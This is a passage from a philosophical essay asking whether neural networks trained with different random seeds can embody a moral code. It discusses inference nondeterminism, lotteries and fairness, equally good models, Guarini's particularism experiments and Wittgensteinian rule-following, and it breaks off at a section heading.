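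A model often gives different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common one 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

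Thinking Machines Lab found that the answers varied mainly because a server groups the requests that arrive together and processes them as a batch. The size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, and so how it rounds them. The server would return the same answers if given exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control how many other people are using it. When the company rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the company found that this plays no part when a typical language model answers a request.

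The differences can be large when a model reasons at length before answering, because one early token can change all the tokens after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 9% depending on the batch size and the number and type of processors. If a moral classifier's two verdicts have almost equal scores, its verdict on a broken promise could depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time. A defender of stochastic codes would not want to count this variation as part of the code, because the recipe includes no distribution for how busy a server will be.

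Developers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab's test took 42 seconds with the improved version of its fix and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS's software also lets users attach a seed to each request, which makes an answer repeatable even when the temperature is above zero. The developer therefore largely decides whether a deployed model answers by repeated draws.

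### When 70% of seeds say "tell the family"

The difference between drawing a seed once and drawing repeatedly matters most when many people bring the same kind of case. Suppose a patient learns that she carries a gene that greatly raises the risk of cancer and forbids her doctor to tell her sisters, who may carry it too. The hospital runs such cases through a moral classifier. In training, 70% of seeds produce a network that returns "tell the family", and the other 30% produce one that returns "keep the secret".

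If the hospital trains one network and uses it for everyone, all families in this situation get the same verdict. There is a 70% chance that the doctors tell every family and a 30% chance that they tell none. If the hospital instead makes a new draw for each family, the chance that it tells the first and not the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The chance of the reverse is also 0.21. Two like cases therefore receive different verdicts with probability

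2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The doctors tell an average of 70 out of 100 families under either arrangement. With a single draw they tell either all 100 or none, and with repeated draws they usually tell close to 70.

Repeated draws also let people resubmit a case until they get the verdict they want. If each draw has a 30% chance of returning "keep the secret", a doctor who prefers that verdict has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting it at least once in five attempts. Even if 99.9% of networks classify torturing a prisoner for fun as wrong, a service that draws a new network for each request will permit it about ten times in 10,000 requests. Drawing one network and using it for every request carries only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a network that permits torture, but that network would permit it every time.

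A defender of repeated draws can say that the hospital treated the families alike because each had the same 70% chance. That answer is sometimes good enough, as it is for a fair raffle. But the families wanted to know whether the sisters' health outweighed the patient's wish for secrecy, and if the facts are the same in both cases, it is hard to see how the answer could differ.

The single draw gives consistent answers only among hospitals that use the network it produces. If every hospital trains its own network, two hospitals will disagree with probability 0.42, and whether a patient's secret is kept may depend on which side of town she lives on. Consistency across a country would require all hospitals to use the same network, or at least the same draw.

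Hospitals could also get consistent verdicts from the probabilities without adopting a network. They could draw one number *u* between 0 and 1, publish it, and tell the family whenever the probability of "tell the family" is greater than *u*. Every case with a probability of 0.7 would then get the same verdict, and if that verdict was to tell the family, cases with 0.9 would get it too. But this is also a single draw, and it leaves the hospitals with an ordinary code that has a threshold. They might reasonably ask why they should draw the threshold at random instead of discussing where to put it.

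### When everyone should roll a die

In some situations a code that leaves nothing to chance is bound to fail. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes one called the Platonia dilemma. Twenty people each receive a letter offering them a billion dollars if they are the only one of the twenty to reply. They don't know who the others are and can't communicate or share the prize.

Suppose all twenty follow the same code. If it tells them to reply, twenty telegrams arrive and nobody wins. If it tells them not to, nobody wins either. Now suppose the code tells each person to reply with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one reply is

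20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this probability is highest when *p* = 1/20, where it equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Each person then has just under a 2% chance of becoming a billionaire. As the number of players *N* grows, with each replying with probability 1/*N*, the chance that someone wins falls toward 1/*e*, or about 37%.

Readers objected that a player who loses the die roll has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter answered that anyone who does so never really decided to abide by the die. For people who doubt their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and irrevocably sends or withholds the telegram according to the result.

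Codes are more likely than individual decisions to need chance in this way, because they address many people at once. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, discusses a similar argument by the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, using the example of a bar that is pleasant only when some people go and others stay home. A rule naming who may go on Thursdays would be complicated, and those left out might think it unfair. Everyone can instead follow the same rule, "go with a certain probability".

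This shows that chance can help, but it supports only codes that require people to hold a lottery. "Reply with probability 1/20" is a definite instruction, and a deterministic network could return it to everyone who asked. A random seed can't replace the lottery. If the twenty players all consult one network that returns either "reply" or "don't reply", they all do the same thing and lose, whichever seed produced it. If each consults a separately trained network, they do well only if about one seed in twenty leads to "reply", and nothing in training aims at that figure. If 70% of the networks returned "reply", the chance of exactly one telegram would be less than two in a billion.

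### Fair lotteries

Fairness can also be a reason to use chance. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor describes the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher John Taurek. A rescuer has a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it, while five others need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek was inclined to toss a coin, because this would give each of the six an equal chance of surviving and so express equal concern for them. Lawlor replies that numbers matter, but denies that one must choose between counting people and giving them chances. In *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue that many readers attribute to Taurek the principle that a rescuer must give everybody an equal chance, when his own position was weaker.

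John Broome's more general theory holds that people can have claims to a good, and that fairness requires satisfying these claims in proportion to their strength. Money can be divided this way, but a kidney can't. A lottery gives each candidate a chance at the kidney as a partial substitute for it, and the chances should reflect the strength of their claims. Someone whose claim is twice as strong as her rival's should have a two-thirds chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected that it is almost impossible to work out the right weights, though Sharadin argues that their objection doesn't undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. That account concerns only fairness, and in a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome accepts that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get nothing. Some other value must therefore explain why the surgeon shouldn't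 throw the kidney away.

These arguments apply only when people have competing claims to something they can't share. A harmless broken promise involves no such competition, since the verdicts "wrong" and "permitted" are not people with claims. The hospital's case comes closer, because the patient has a claim to her secret and her sisters have a claim to information that might save their lives. On Broome's theory, a 70% chance of telling the family might be fair if the sisters' claim were 7/3 times as strong as the patient's. But training doesn't measure the strength of claims. The 70% could come from a choice about starting weights, as in the two-weight network, and a lottery with accidental odds is not fair for Broome's reason. Many people would also think that the doctor should simply tell the sisters if their claim is more than twice as strong.

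Fair lotteries also have to exclude improper influence. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends lotteries for school places, arguing that they are fair because they give equal chances to people with equal claims. He adds that a purpose-built lottery can be better than a "natural" one when the natural one may be biased. A seed that a developer happened to type in is more like a natural lottery. Even if nobody tried other seeds first, the people affected had no say in the odds and usually don't know that a draw took place.

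### Why randomising is rarely better than choosing

A person who has to choose between two acts, and isn't distributing anything, usually has no reason to prefer a lottery. According to standard decision theory, the value of a lottery between acts A and B is the average of their expected values,

*p* × U(A) + (1 − *p*) × U(B),

and an average can't be greater than the larger of the two numbers. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee values telling the family at 10 and keeping the secret at 6. A 70/30 lottery is worth 8.8, so the committee does better by telling the family. If the two acts are equally good, the lottery is as good as either and no better. As Zollman points out, rationality may then permit a coin toss but never requires one.

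Zollman finds several exceptions, most of which share a drawback. Someone who strictly prefers the lottery to either act will be disappointed whenever she learns the result, because she now faces an act she ranked below the lottery. She would rather toss the coin again, and the same thing would happen after the next toss.

The least controversial exception comes from a puzzle about memory. An absent-minded professor has to turn after the second of two identical barns to get home, and when she reaches a barn she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0 and driving past both barns 1. If she always turns she gets 0, and if she never turns she gets 1. If she turns at each barn with probability 1/4, she gets 9/8 on average, because she might then get home, which is impossible under either fixed plan. A moral classifier isn't in this position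 if users tell it everything relevant about their case.

Conflicts between values seem a more promising reason to let seeds decide. Zollman describes a traveller who must choose between a flight that is good for his career and one that is good for his family, but can't weigh the two. If only one of these matters, the flight that serves it is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin is worth 0.5 however he weighs them, so he would toss one if he looked only at the worst case. The hospital's ethics committee might reason similarly if it couldn't compare health with privacy. But a lottery that favours health 70/30 is worth only 0.3 if privacy is all that matters. Even this argument for chance therefore supports a fair coin over the odds that the seeds happen to supply.

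Another reason to randomise does apply to seeds. In medical trials, scientists assign patients to treatments at random partly because sceptics might otherwise suspect them of arranging the groups to get the result they wanted. A team that takes its seed from a public lottery can answer the same suspicion about its network's verdicts. Zollman notes that chance is useful here because of its effect on other people, not because the scientist benefits from being uncertain about her own choice. This reason also applies only to how the team picks the seed. A sceptic who learns that nobody rigged the verdict on the patient's secret may still think the verdict is wrong.

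Many game theorists now interpret the probabilities in a randomised strategy as a description of what the other players don't know, which challenges the stochastic view more directly. Players in games like poker need to be unpredictable, and the textbook advice is to bluff with a certain probability. But a player can also decide when to bluff by a fixed rule that depends on her hidden cards. She then knows exactly what she will do, and only her opponents have to think in probabilities. The hospital's 70% can be understood in the same way. Before training, it describes everyone's uncertainty about which network they will get. Afterward, it describes only the uncertainty of people who haven't yet seen the network's answer.

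Ordinary people seem to share the theorists' reluctance to randomise. In the experiments in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen 2010), people strongly opposed settling dilemmas by tossing a coin, even when they agreed that no argument was decisive. They saw the coin toss as "inappropriate but fair", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

### Whether an arbitrary verdict wrongs anyone

The patient whose doctors reveal her secret might complain that the decision was arbitrary, since another seed would have protected her. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have examined this kind of complaint, mainly about algorithms that evaluate job applicants and borrowers. They conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision doesn't in itself wrong anyone.

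They reach this conclusion by asking what "arbitrary" could mean. An algorithm follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. Even an algorithm that uses random numbers follows a rule at a higher level of description. The most plausible complaint is that the employer's method serves her own aims badly, but people have no general duty to others to pursue their own aims efficiently. An employer who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces is foolish, but on this account she doesn't wrong the applicants with brown ones. She would wrong them by discriminating if she rejected them because of their race, or perhaps by breaking a commitment if she had announced different criteria and they had relied on them.

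Creel and Hellman give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two cases are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a test meant to find good widget makers passes one and fails another who is equally skilled, the test is worse than it could be, but that is again mainly the employer's problem.

This argument is persuasive about shoelaces but applies poorly to moral codes. An employer may largely pursue her own ends, but a hospital owes the patient and her sisters a decision that takes their interests seriously, and Creel and Hellman accept that failing in such a duty is wrong. A verdict that an act was wrong is also a claim about the person who did it. She can fairly ask what in her conduct supports that claim, and the fact that 70% of seeds lead to it is not part of her conduct. A published code also resembles announced criteria, since people may rely on it when deciding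 what to do.

Creel and Hellman are troubled by arbitrariness at scale. If a thousand employers each have their own odd preferences, an applicant rejected by one can try the next. If they all use one algorithm, the same people may be shut out everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend more randomness, with each decision using a model drawn at random from the good ones. They imagine a pool with ten qualified applicants, in which one model misses only Juan and an equally accurate one misses only Alice. If twenty employers all use the first model, Juan has no chance with any of them. If each draws one of the two at random, the chance that all twenty reject him is less than one in a million.

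This recommendation conflicts with the case for drawing once. One network for the whole country treats every harmless promise-breaker alike, but if employers all screen applicants with its verdicts, a person it condemns will be rejected everywhere. Separate draws give her another chance but make the verdicts inconsistent. Whether consistency or another chance matters more depends on how people use the verdicts. It makes sense to spread opportunities such as jobs and loans around, but much less sense to give different moral verdicts to people who have done the same thing.

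### Choosing among equally good models

Computer scientists call the models that perform about equally well on a task the Rashomon set. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) review proposals for what to do with it. Some researchers consider it arbitrary to use any single model from the set. Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, disagree because a model that serves the decision-maker's purposes as well as any other isn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. They agree that relying on one model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its use at scale.

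One proposal is to draw a model at random. Another is to combine the models' predictions and make no decision where they conflict too much. A third is to measure how much the predictions for each person vary and hold a lottery only for people whose predictions vary a lot. Researchers have also developed methods that reconcile two models by using the cases where they disagree to build a more accurate one.

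If the hospital followed a majority vote among networks, it would tell every family. Declining to decide would return the case to the ethics committee, which would also learn that the networks are divided. Both approaches treat like cases alike, and neither leaves the verdict to chance if the team trains enough networks. The team would be using the distribution as evidence about which cases are hard, rather than as the code itself.

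A random draw from the set also may not give every good option a chance. Jain and colleagues point out that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants. If the applicants are equally qualified, all these choices are equally good, but the available models may produce only a few of them. Biases in the data can make every good model treat the same qualified person as a risk, so drawing among the models gives her no chance. In their healthcare case study, the same people kept losing out even when the researchers used many models. A draw among two-weight networks likewise gives the "both" and "either" functions no chance.

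Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (*Be Intentional About Fairness!*, 2025) give a further reason not to leave the choice to chance. They worked out how to sample uniformly from all the equally accurate ways of classifying a given set of people, and how to find the fairest by standard measures, such as whether different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. A random draw was typically much less fair than the fairest model. Equally accurate models are therefore not necessarily equally good overall, and decision theory allows a coin toss only between equally good options. A team that cares about privacy or honesty could check whether its networks differ in those respects before choosing one at random.

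### Drawing a moral theory by lot

Someone who accepts all this might still favor using chance when people don't know which moral theory is true. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes that they pick a theory at random, giving each a probability equal to their confidence in it. Its example is a person who is 1% confident in Kantian ethics, about 30% in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and about 69% in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total well-being. She draws a number from 0 to 100, gets 31, and acts as an average utilitarian. She draws again whenever her confidence changes or at regular intervals, such as every day.

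One attraction of the proposal is that she doesn't need a common scale for comparing what different theories value, which nobody has found a satisfactory way to construct. Another is that a theory only slightly ahead of its rivals doesn't determine every decision. But the draw doesn't depend on how much is at stake. She may follow average utilitarianism on a day when an option is barely better by its standard but disastrous by the standard of total utilitarianism. The post's verdict is lukewarm, and it suggests that some way of weighing the theories against each other is probably better.

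A commenter objected to drawing repeatedly. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $10 and the other fake money, and someone is 55% confident that the $10 is in the first. She pays $1 for an envelope and then has 100 opportunities to swap it for the other at $1 a time. Keeping the first envelope gains her $4.50 on average, and keeping the second gains her $3.50. If she instead draws again at each opportunity, choosing the first with probability 0.55, she swaps with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495 each time and spends about $50 in total trying to get $10. The same formula gave the chance of treating two families differently.

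Another commenter replied that moral value may not resemble a fixed sum in an envelope, because the amount at stake can change from one decision to the next. The commenter added that some practical inconsistency might be worth accepting to keep unlikely theories with enormous stakes from dominating decisions. The first commenter then replaced the money in the example with small wrongs. If each swap is slightly wrong according to both theories, then making enough swaps is worse, according to both, than choosing either envelope and keeping it.

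The objection applies when decisions build on one another, not to every repeated draw. If the hospital decides about a hundred unrelated families, a draw for one doesn't harm the others. But suppose a doctor consults the classifier before promising a patient secrecy, and again a week later when the patient's sister asks what is wrong. With a fresh draw each time, there is a 21% chance that the first network favours secrecy and the second favours telling the family. The doctor then makes a promise and breaks it, which may well be worse by both networks' standards than following either one throughout.

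A person's confidence in a theory also differs from a frequency among seeds. The person in the example is 69% confident in total utilitarianism because she has thought about the arguments. If 69% of networks behave like total utilitarians, that might reflect the data or the starting weights. The sortition proposal gives a team a reason to draw among networks only if the team has grounds for treating the share of seeds as a measure of how likely each network is to be right.

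A single draw at least keeps the doctor from breaking her promise, because the same network answers on both occasions. But once the hospital has drawn a network, the staff follow its verdicts, and the 70% is only the probability that they would get a network of that kind.

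## The view that none of these is a code

Anyone who identifies the moral code with the recipe, the seed, the trained model or the distribution over verdicts assumes that training produces one. Some philosophers have denied this because they think a network can learn to judge cases well without a code, as a sensible person does. Others think the network acquires neither a code nor good judgment, because a set of examples doesn't determine how to judge new cases.

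### Learning from cases

The hopeful version comes from Dancy's reply to the argument that nobody could learn what "right" means without a shared pattern. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* he suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn it without one. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, separates this into two claims, that a network might extend what it learned from old cases to new ones, and that it might do so without general principles of any kind. A network that did both would be a small working model of moral competence without a code.

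Guarini points out that the rules networks run on, such as the formula for adjusting their weights, aren't substantive moral rules. The same formula can train a network to read handwriting, and studying it wouldn't teach anyone anything about promises.

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) had similar hopes. He sketched an account of moral knowledge and learning in terms of neural networks, though he added that a theory of the brain would not be a theory of justice. *Rules*, an essay that questions whether morality rests on rules, points out that wolves, lions and chimpanzees live in groups with a complex social order, which adults have to respect and the young have to learn. None of these animals has a language to state rules in. This is good evidence that learners can manage without stated rules. It doesn't show that nobody could state them, since a biologist who watched a pack for long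 enough could write down rules such as who eats first.

### A network trained on Jack and Jill

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion by training a small network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students. According to Graff (2024), who is sceptical about such systems, the network extended those intuitions to new cases with some accuracy. Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more of a problem.

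Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early experiment in which Guarini trained a network on 22 cases. In these cases, Jack killing Jill is permissible if innocent lives are saved, but not if he makes a lot of money. Guarini usually included each case twice, with Jack and Jill each as the killer. Without the second version, the network could have learned that Jack may kill and Jill may not.

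Guarini later built a larger version. Each case includes who acted, whether that person killed someone or allowed someone to die, and who the other person was. It may also include some of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives one phrase at a time, and its 24 hidden units combine the new phrase with a copy of their previous values, which serves as a short-term memory. At the end, a single output unit should give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training was faster when the network had to classify each case piece by piece as it came in, and some networks learned the cases only that way.

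Guarini then tried to find out what the network had learned. No training case consisted only of "Jack kills Jill", but when he entered those words, the network returned "impermissible". It returned "permissible" when he entered a case in which Jill did something to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden, with a meaningless code in place of the verb. The verdict was "impermissible" in all 37 cases where someone killed to escape a burden and "permissible" in all 37 where someone allowed another person to die for the same reason.

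Guarini's explanation is that, in this network, killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour, but killing has more weight. These are contributory principles, which Dancy also rejects. The network therefore supports the first part of his suggestion and seems to contradict the second.

Dancy's supporters could reply that killing-to-escape-a-burden works as a single whole, so the network doesn't weigh one part against the other. Guarini finds this hard to reconcile with the activity in the network's hidden units, where one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's output was "impermissible". This would make sense if escaping a burden pulls a case toward permissibility. He also argues that if features had no tendencies outside the cases they occur in, a learner couldn't apply anything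 it had learned to a new case and would need a separate entry for each one, as in a lookup table. The abstract of a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, also treats the more radical forms of particularism as an obstacle both for neural networks and for programs with written rules.

Guarini's cases, though, were built from only two actions, six motives and eight consequences, so a few contributory principles may be nearly all there was to learn. Guarini had also decided in advance which features could matter. None of his cases mentions what the killer was wearing, so the network never had to learn that clothes are irrelevant. A network that learned from ordinary descriptions would face a harder task, and might not contain principles that anyone could find so easily.

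### Seeds as competent judges

If training produces judgment rather than a code, disagreement between networks trained with different seeds looks less troubling. Two experienced judges with similar training can agree about clear cases but pass different sentences in the same hard case, and nobody concludes that one of them must be incompetent or following a secret code. On the hopeful view, two networks that disagree about a harmless broken promise are in the same position.

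But human judges can also change each other's minds, and Guarini's small network had trouble with this kind of revision. He uses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself, and some of them also think abortion is wrong even after rape. Some of Thomson's readers revised their view of abortion when they noticed how similar the two cases are. Guarini's network encoded a similarity of this kind in its hidden units, but it had no further process for detecting the similarity and revising the verdict.

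The two-weight networks are even less able to persuade each other, because a score is not a reason. Current language models are more like human judges, because they can give reasons, respond to objections and change their answers. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict, but people are often wrong about their own reasons too.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the comparison for a different reason. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. If Adam lets him die, his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral thinking, although it would not be shallow to use an app to work out a mortgage. Anyone could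 do the mortgage calculation for Adam, but the decision about his father is his own, and he will have to live with it.

On this account, two people in Adam's position might decide differently, and each person's life would help explain their decision. Sparrow also thinks that the best moral advice comes from people who have faced something similar. Two networks that started from seeds 42 and 43 don't differ in what they have lived through. Still, Sparrow's argument is mainly about who should make a decision, and it leaves open whether the app's advice was good. It also has less force when a hospital needs one policy for all its patients, because that policy shouldn't depend on the life of whoever writes it.

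### Continuing a series

The sceptical version starts from an example in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The first time they go beyond 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher protests, but the pupil thinks he has gone on in the same way. Every number he wrote during the lessons was correct, so the teacher can't find the mistake in the examples.

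A little algebra shows how much freedom the examples leave. The formula

2*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, whatever the value of *c*, because one of the brackets is always zero. The fifth term is 10 + 24*c*. If *c* is 0 the series continues with 10, and if *c* is 1 it continues with 34. Any other number is possible with a suitable *c*.

The teacher might state the rule, "add 2 each time". But the pupil may take this to mean what others would express as "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". A second rule explaining the first would also need interpreting, and so would a third, so no number of rules solves the problem that the examples left.

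Delphi once gave answers rather like this pupil's. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it whether he should kill one person to save another, and it said no. It approved of killing one person to save 100 but not of killing one to save 101. Many people would refuse in all three cases, and some would approve if enough lives were at stake, but it is hard to imagine anyone approving at 100 and refusing at 101.

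In practice, nearly all pupils write 1,002 after 1,000. Wittgenstein explains this by saying that people learn to follow the customs of a community, which they can do because they share what he called a form of life. Graff expands on this with the work of the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who mentions shared "routes of interest and feeling" and a shared sense of what is similar to what. Some of this has to be there before any teaching starts, because a child who looks at the teacher's finger instead of where it points will learn very little from pointing. The rest comes from upbringing.

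### What networks lack

Graff argues that networks have neither human biology nor a human upbringing, so there is no good reason to expect them to continue moral examples as people would. Children who do something wrong also get much more than the label a classifier gets. A parent may ask, "How would you feel if someone did that to you?", and the parent's tone of voice helps too.

One of Graff's examples is a robot that looks after a forgetful patient who mustn't eat gluten. It correctly learns from training examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the point is to protect him from gluten, but the robot may have learned to react to anything shaped like bread. It would then also stop him from buying gluten-free bread once shops begin to sell it. The case has the same structure as the dataset about promises and harm, because the bread shape and the gluten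 always went together in training.

Graff doubts that more data would solve the problem. He accepts that neural networks have learned to recognize images and to write, other skills that nobody could reduce to rules, but thinks morality is harder in two respects. A moral situation can involve tones of voice and years of shared memories, which are difficult to put into a training example. Society also keeps changing, so new cases may fall outside anything in the data. The first difficulty matters less for a classifier that only has to judge written descriptions. The second is real, but written codes have it too, since a law from 1900 doesn't mention drones.

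Parts of the argument fit Guarini's network better than today's language models. Graff writes that people can't ask a network to imagine another person's point of view or discuss its mistakes with it, and can only retrain it. But users now discuss mistakes with language models, and developers train some of these models on explanations as well as labels. The models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which contains much of what people find outrageous, funny or similar, so they may have absorbed part of a form of life without living it. How large a part is uncertain, and a model can apologize in the right tone without improving its next verdict.

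Graff's conclusion gives a reason not to trust a trained network with important decisions, but it doesn't show that the network contains no code. Graff allows that a network could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, or more often. But nobody can reliably predict that it will, because the usual signs of moral understanding are missing and good results so far don't guarantee good results in new situations.

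Graff thinks codes can work in some limited areas, where people can list nearly everything that matters and say exactly how it matters. Medical triage after a disaster may be one, since many countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. Even there, Graff would prefer written rules to a network trained on examples. But rules can do great damage in areas that need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often because of innocent mistakes on forms. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms.

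### Why networks agree more than the examples require

Training with different seeds looks like an experimental version of Wittgenstein's example. A teacher can't teach the same pupil from scratch twice, but a team can train several networks on identical data and see how each continues. The promise function and the harm function are two such continuations.

The resemblance is only partial, because logic allows far more disagreement than training produces. If only the 59 labelled cases constrained Guarini's network, it could assign verdicts to the 267 test cases in 2²⁶⁷ ways, or more than 10⁸⁰. Two networks choosing among these at random would agree on about half of the test cases. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers agreed on about 89% of pictures they had not trained on, while random answers would have matched on only half even if there had been just two labels. When Li and colleagues'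 networks disagreed about unfamiliar strings, they mostly followed one of a few simple rules, at least roughly.

So something besides the labels narrows the possibilities. The architecture does this in the two-weight network, and weight decay did it in some of Li and colleagues' recipes. In Guarini's network, the way he described the cases must be partly responsible, since a network can't give weight to a detail that isn't in its input.

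Wittgenstein could accept all of this. He knew that pupils nearly always agree, and he wanted to understand how they come to agree when the examples don't force them to. In networks, the architecture and the training procedure help produce agreement, as biology and upbringing do in people. A team can change the architecture or the training procedure and see how the agreement changes, which nobody can do with human biology.

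The comparison can't show that networks which agree with one another also agree with people. For example, someone can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly may now label it "gibbon". The same altered picture often fools several separately trained networks. If moral classifiers shared mistakes like this, training with more seeds wouldn't reveal them, because every run would make the same ones.

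### The argument from disagreement between runs

A simple argument seems to show that the recipe can't be a moral code:

1. If the recipe codified ethics, all runs that followed it faithfully would agree.
2. Some runs follow it faithfully and disagree.
3. So the recipe does not codify ethics.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true of the two-weight network, but the first premise is a problem. Suppose a code settles only the cases in some set *D*, and call a run faithful if its network gives the code's verdict on every case in *D*. Two faithful runs must agree on every case in *D*, but they can differ on any other case. Faithful runs are guaranteed to agree on all cases only if *D* contains every case.

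A disagreement about a harmless broken promise therefore shows only that this case isn't in *D*, and so that the recipe isn't a complete code. Two people who keep the Ten Commandments may disagree about whether to eat meat, but people still consider the Ten Commandments a code.

The argument also fails against some of the other candidates. If the seed is included, there is only one faithful run, at least on deterministic hardware, so no other faithful run can give a different answer. If the trained model is the code, two networks that give different answers are two codes. Even against the recipe, the argument applies to only one recipe at a time, while the uncodifiability thesis is about every finite set of rules. A recipe with another dataset might have settled the case.

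Perfect agreement between seeds would not show that a recipe had codified ethics either. A network whose architecture forces it to return "permitted" for every input will agree with its copies under all seeds. A thousand networks could agree on every case and all give the kind of mistaken verdict that McDowell expects from any set of rules. Disagreement between seeds is thus poor evidence for his thesis, although it does support his view that examples alone don't determine how a learner will treat new cases.

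Perhaps a good code should even leave some cases open. If morally competent people still disagree about harmless broken promises after careful thought, a recipe whose runs also give different answers may better describe what those people know than one whose runs all return "wrong".

### Whether the thesis is trivial

The uncodifiability thesis may be less interesting than it sounds, because its truth depends so much on what counts as a code. On a broad definition, any procedure a computer can carry out is a code. Seo and Thorson come close to this definition in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, where they treat rules as computable procedures and assume that human moral reasoning is also a kind of computation.

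Seo and Thorson begin with the writer Jean Kerr, who was expecting dinner guests and told her young sons to keep out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and not leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the dining table, because she hadn't thought to forbid it. McDowell would say that even a longer list could not have replaced good sense. Seo and Thorson say that knowing how and when to apply a rule takes further rules, many of which people use unconsciously, and that "it's rules all the way down".

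If we use "code" that way, every trained network contains a code, and a machine that judged as well as a competent person would refute the uncodifiability thesis by definition. But that refutation would be trivial. Dancy's suggestion that a network might manage without principles would be false before anyone had trained a network, and Guarini's experiment would have been unnecessary.

Seo and Thorson distinguish being governed by a rule from following one. A falling rock is governed by the law of gravity but can't misapply it. Someone who works out a tip in a restaurant follows a rule and can get it wrong, and other people can point out the error. A network's relation to its own weights is like the rock's relation to gravity, so if a moral code has to be something that one can follow badly, a procedure isn't a code just because it's computable. Seo and Thorson also think that whether someone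 is following a rule correctly depends on a community that can judge this, and they admit that in ethics there may be no community everyone accepts.

On a narrow definition, only short and readable rules are codes. Guarini's "surveyable" standards fit this definition, because a person can use them as premises in deciding what to do. The uncodifiability thesis is then very probably true, but it is also true of many skills unrelated to morality. English speakers know at once that "a red big balloon" sounds wrong, without consulting anything like *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, which runs to more than 1,800 pages. Seo and Thorson give the simpler example of recognizing the letter A, which readers do effortlessly but which took complex and subtle rules to explain.

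Philosophers in McDowell's tradition may be happy with this result. Graff reports that Martha Nussbaum compares moral sensitivity to playing jazz and that Stuart Hampshire compares it to translating texts. But on the narrow definition, the thesis no longer supports Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's conclusion that no machine can exercise moral judgment. Computers now translate texts and write grammatical sentences, although nobody gave them a short list of rules for either, so the lack of such a list for morality doesn't show that they can't exercise moral judgment.

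Both definitions also make the experiment with two seeds irrelevant. Under the broad definition, each network contains a code even if no two networks agree, and under the narrow one, a recipe with billions of weights would not produce a code even if every seed led to the same verdicts. Anyone who thinks agreement between runs matters must have in mind a definition between the two.

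## What a code must do to count as one

A definition between the broad one and the narrow one must say what people need a code for. Lawyers have long experience with this question because courts must decide disputes under codes that are vague, incomplete and sometimes out of date. Their experience bears on three demands one might make of a moral code: that it settle every case, that people can find out what it requires, and that somebody can be held responsible for its verdicts.

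### Why legal codes have gaps

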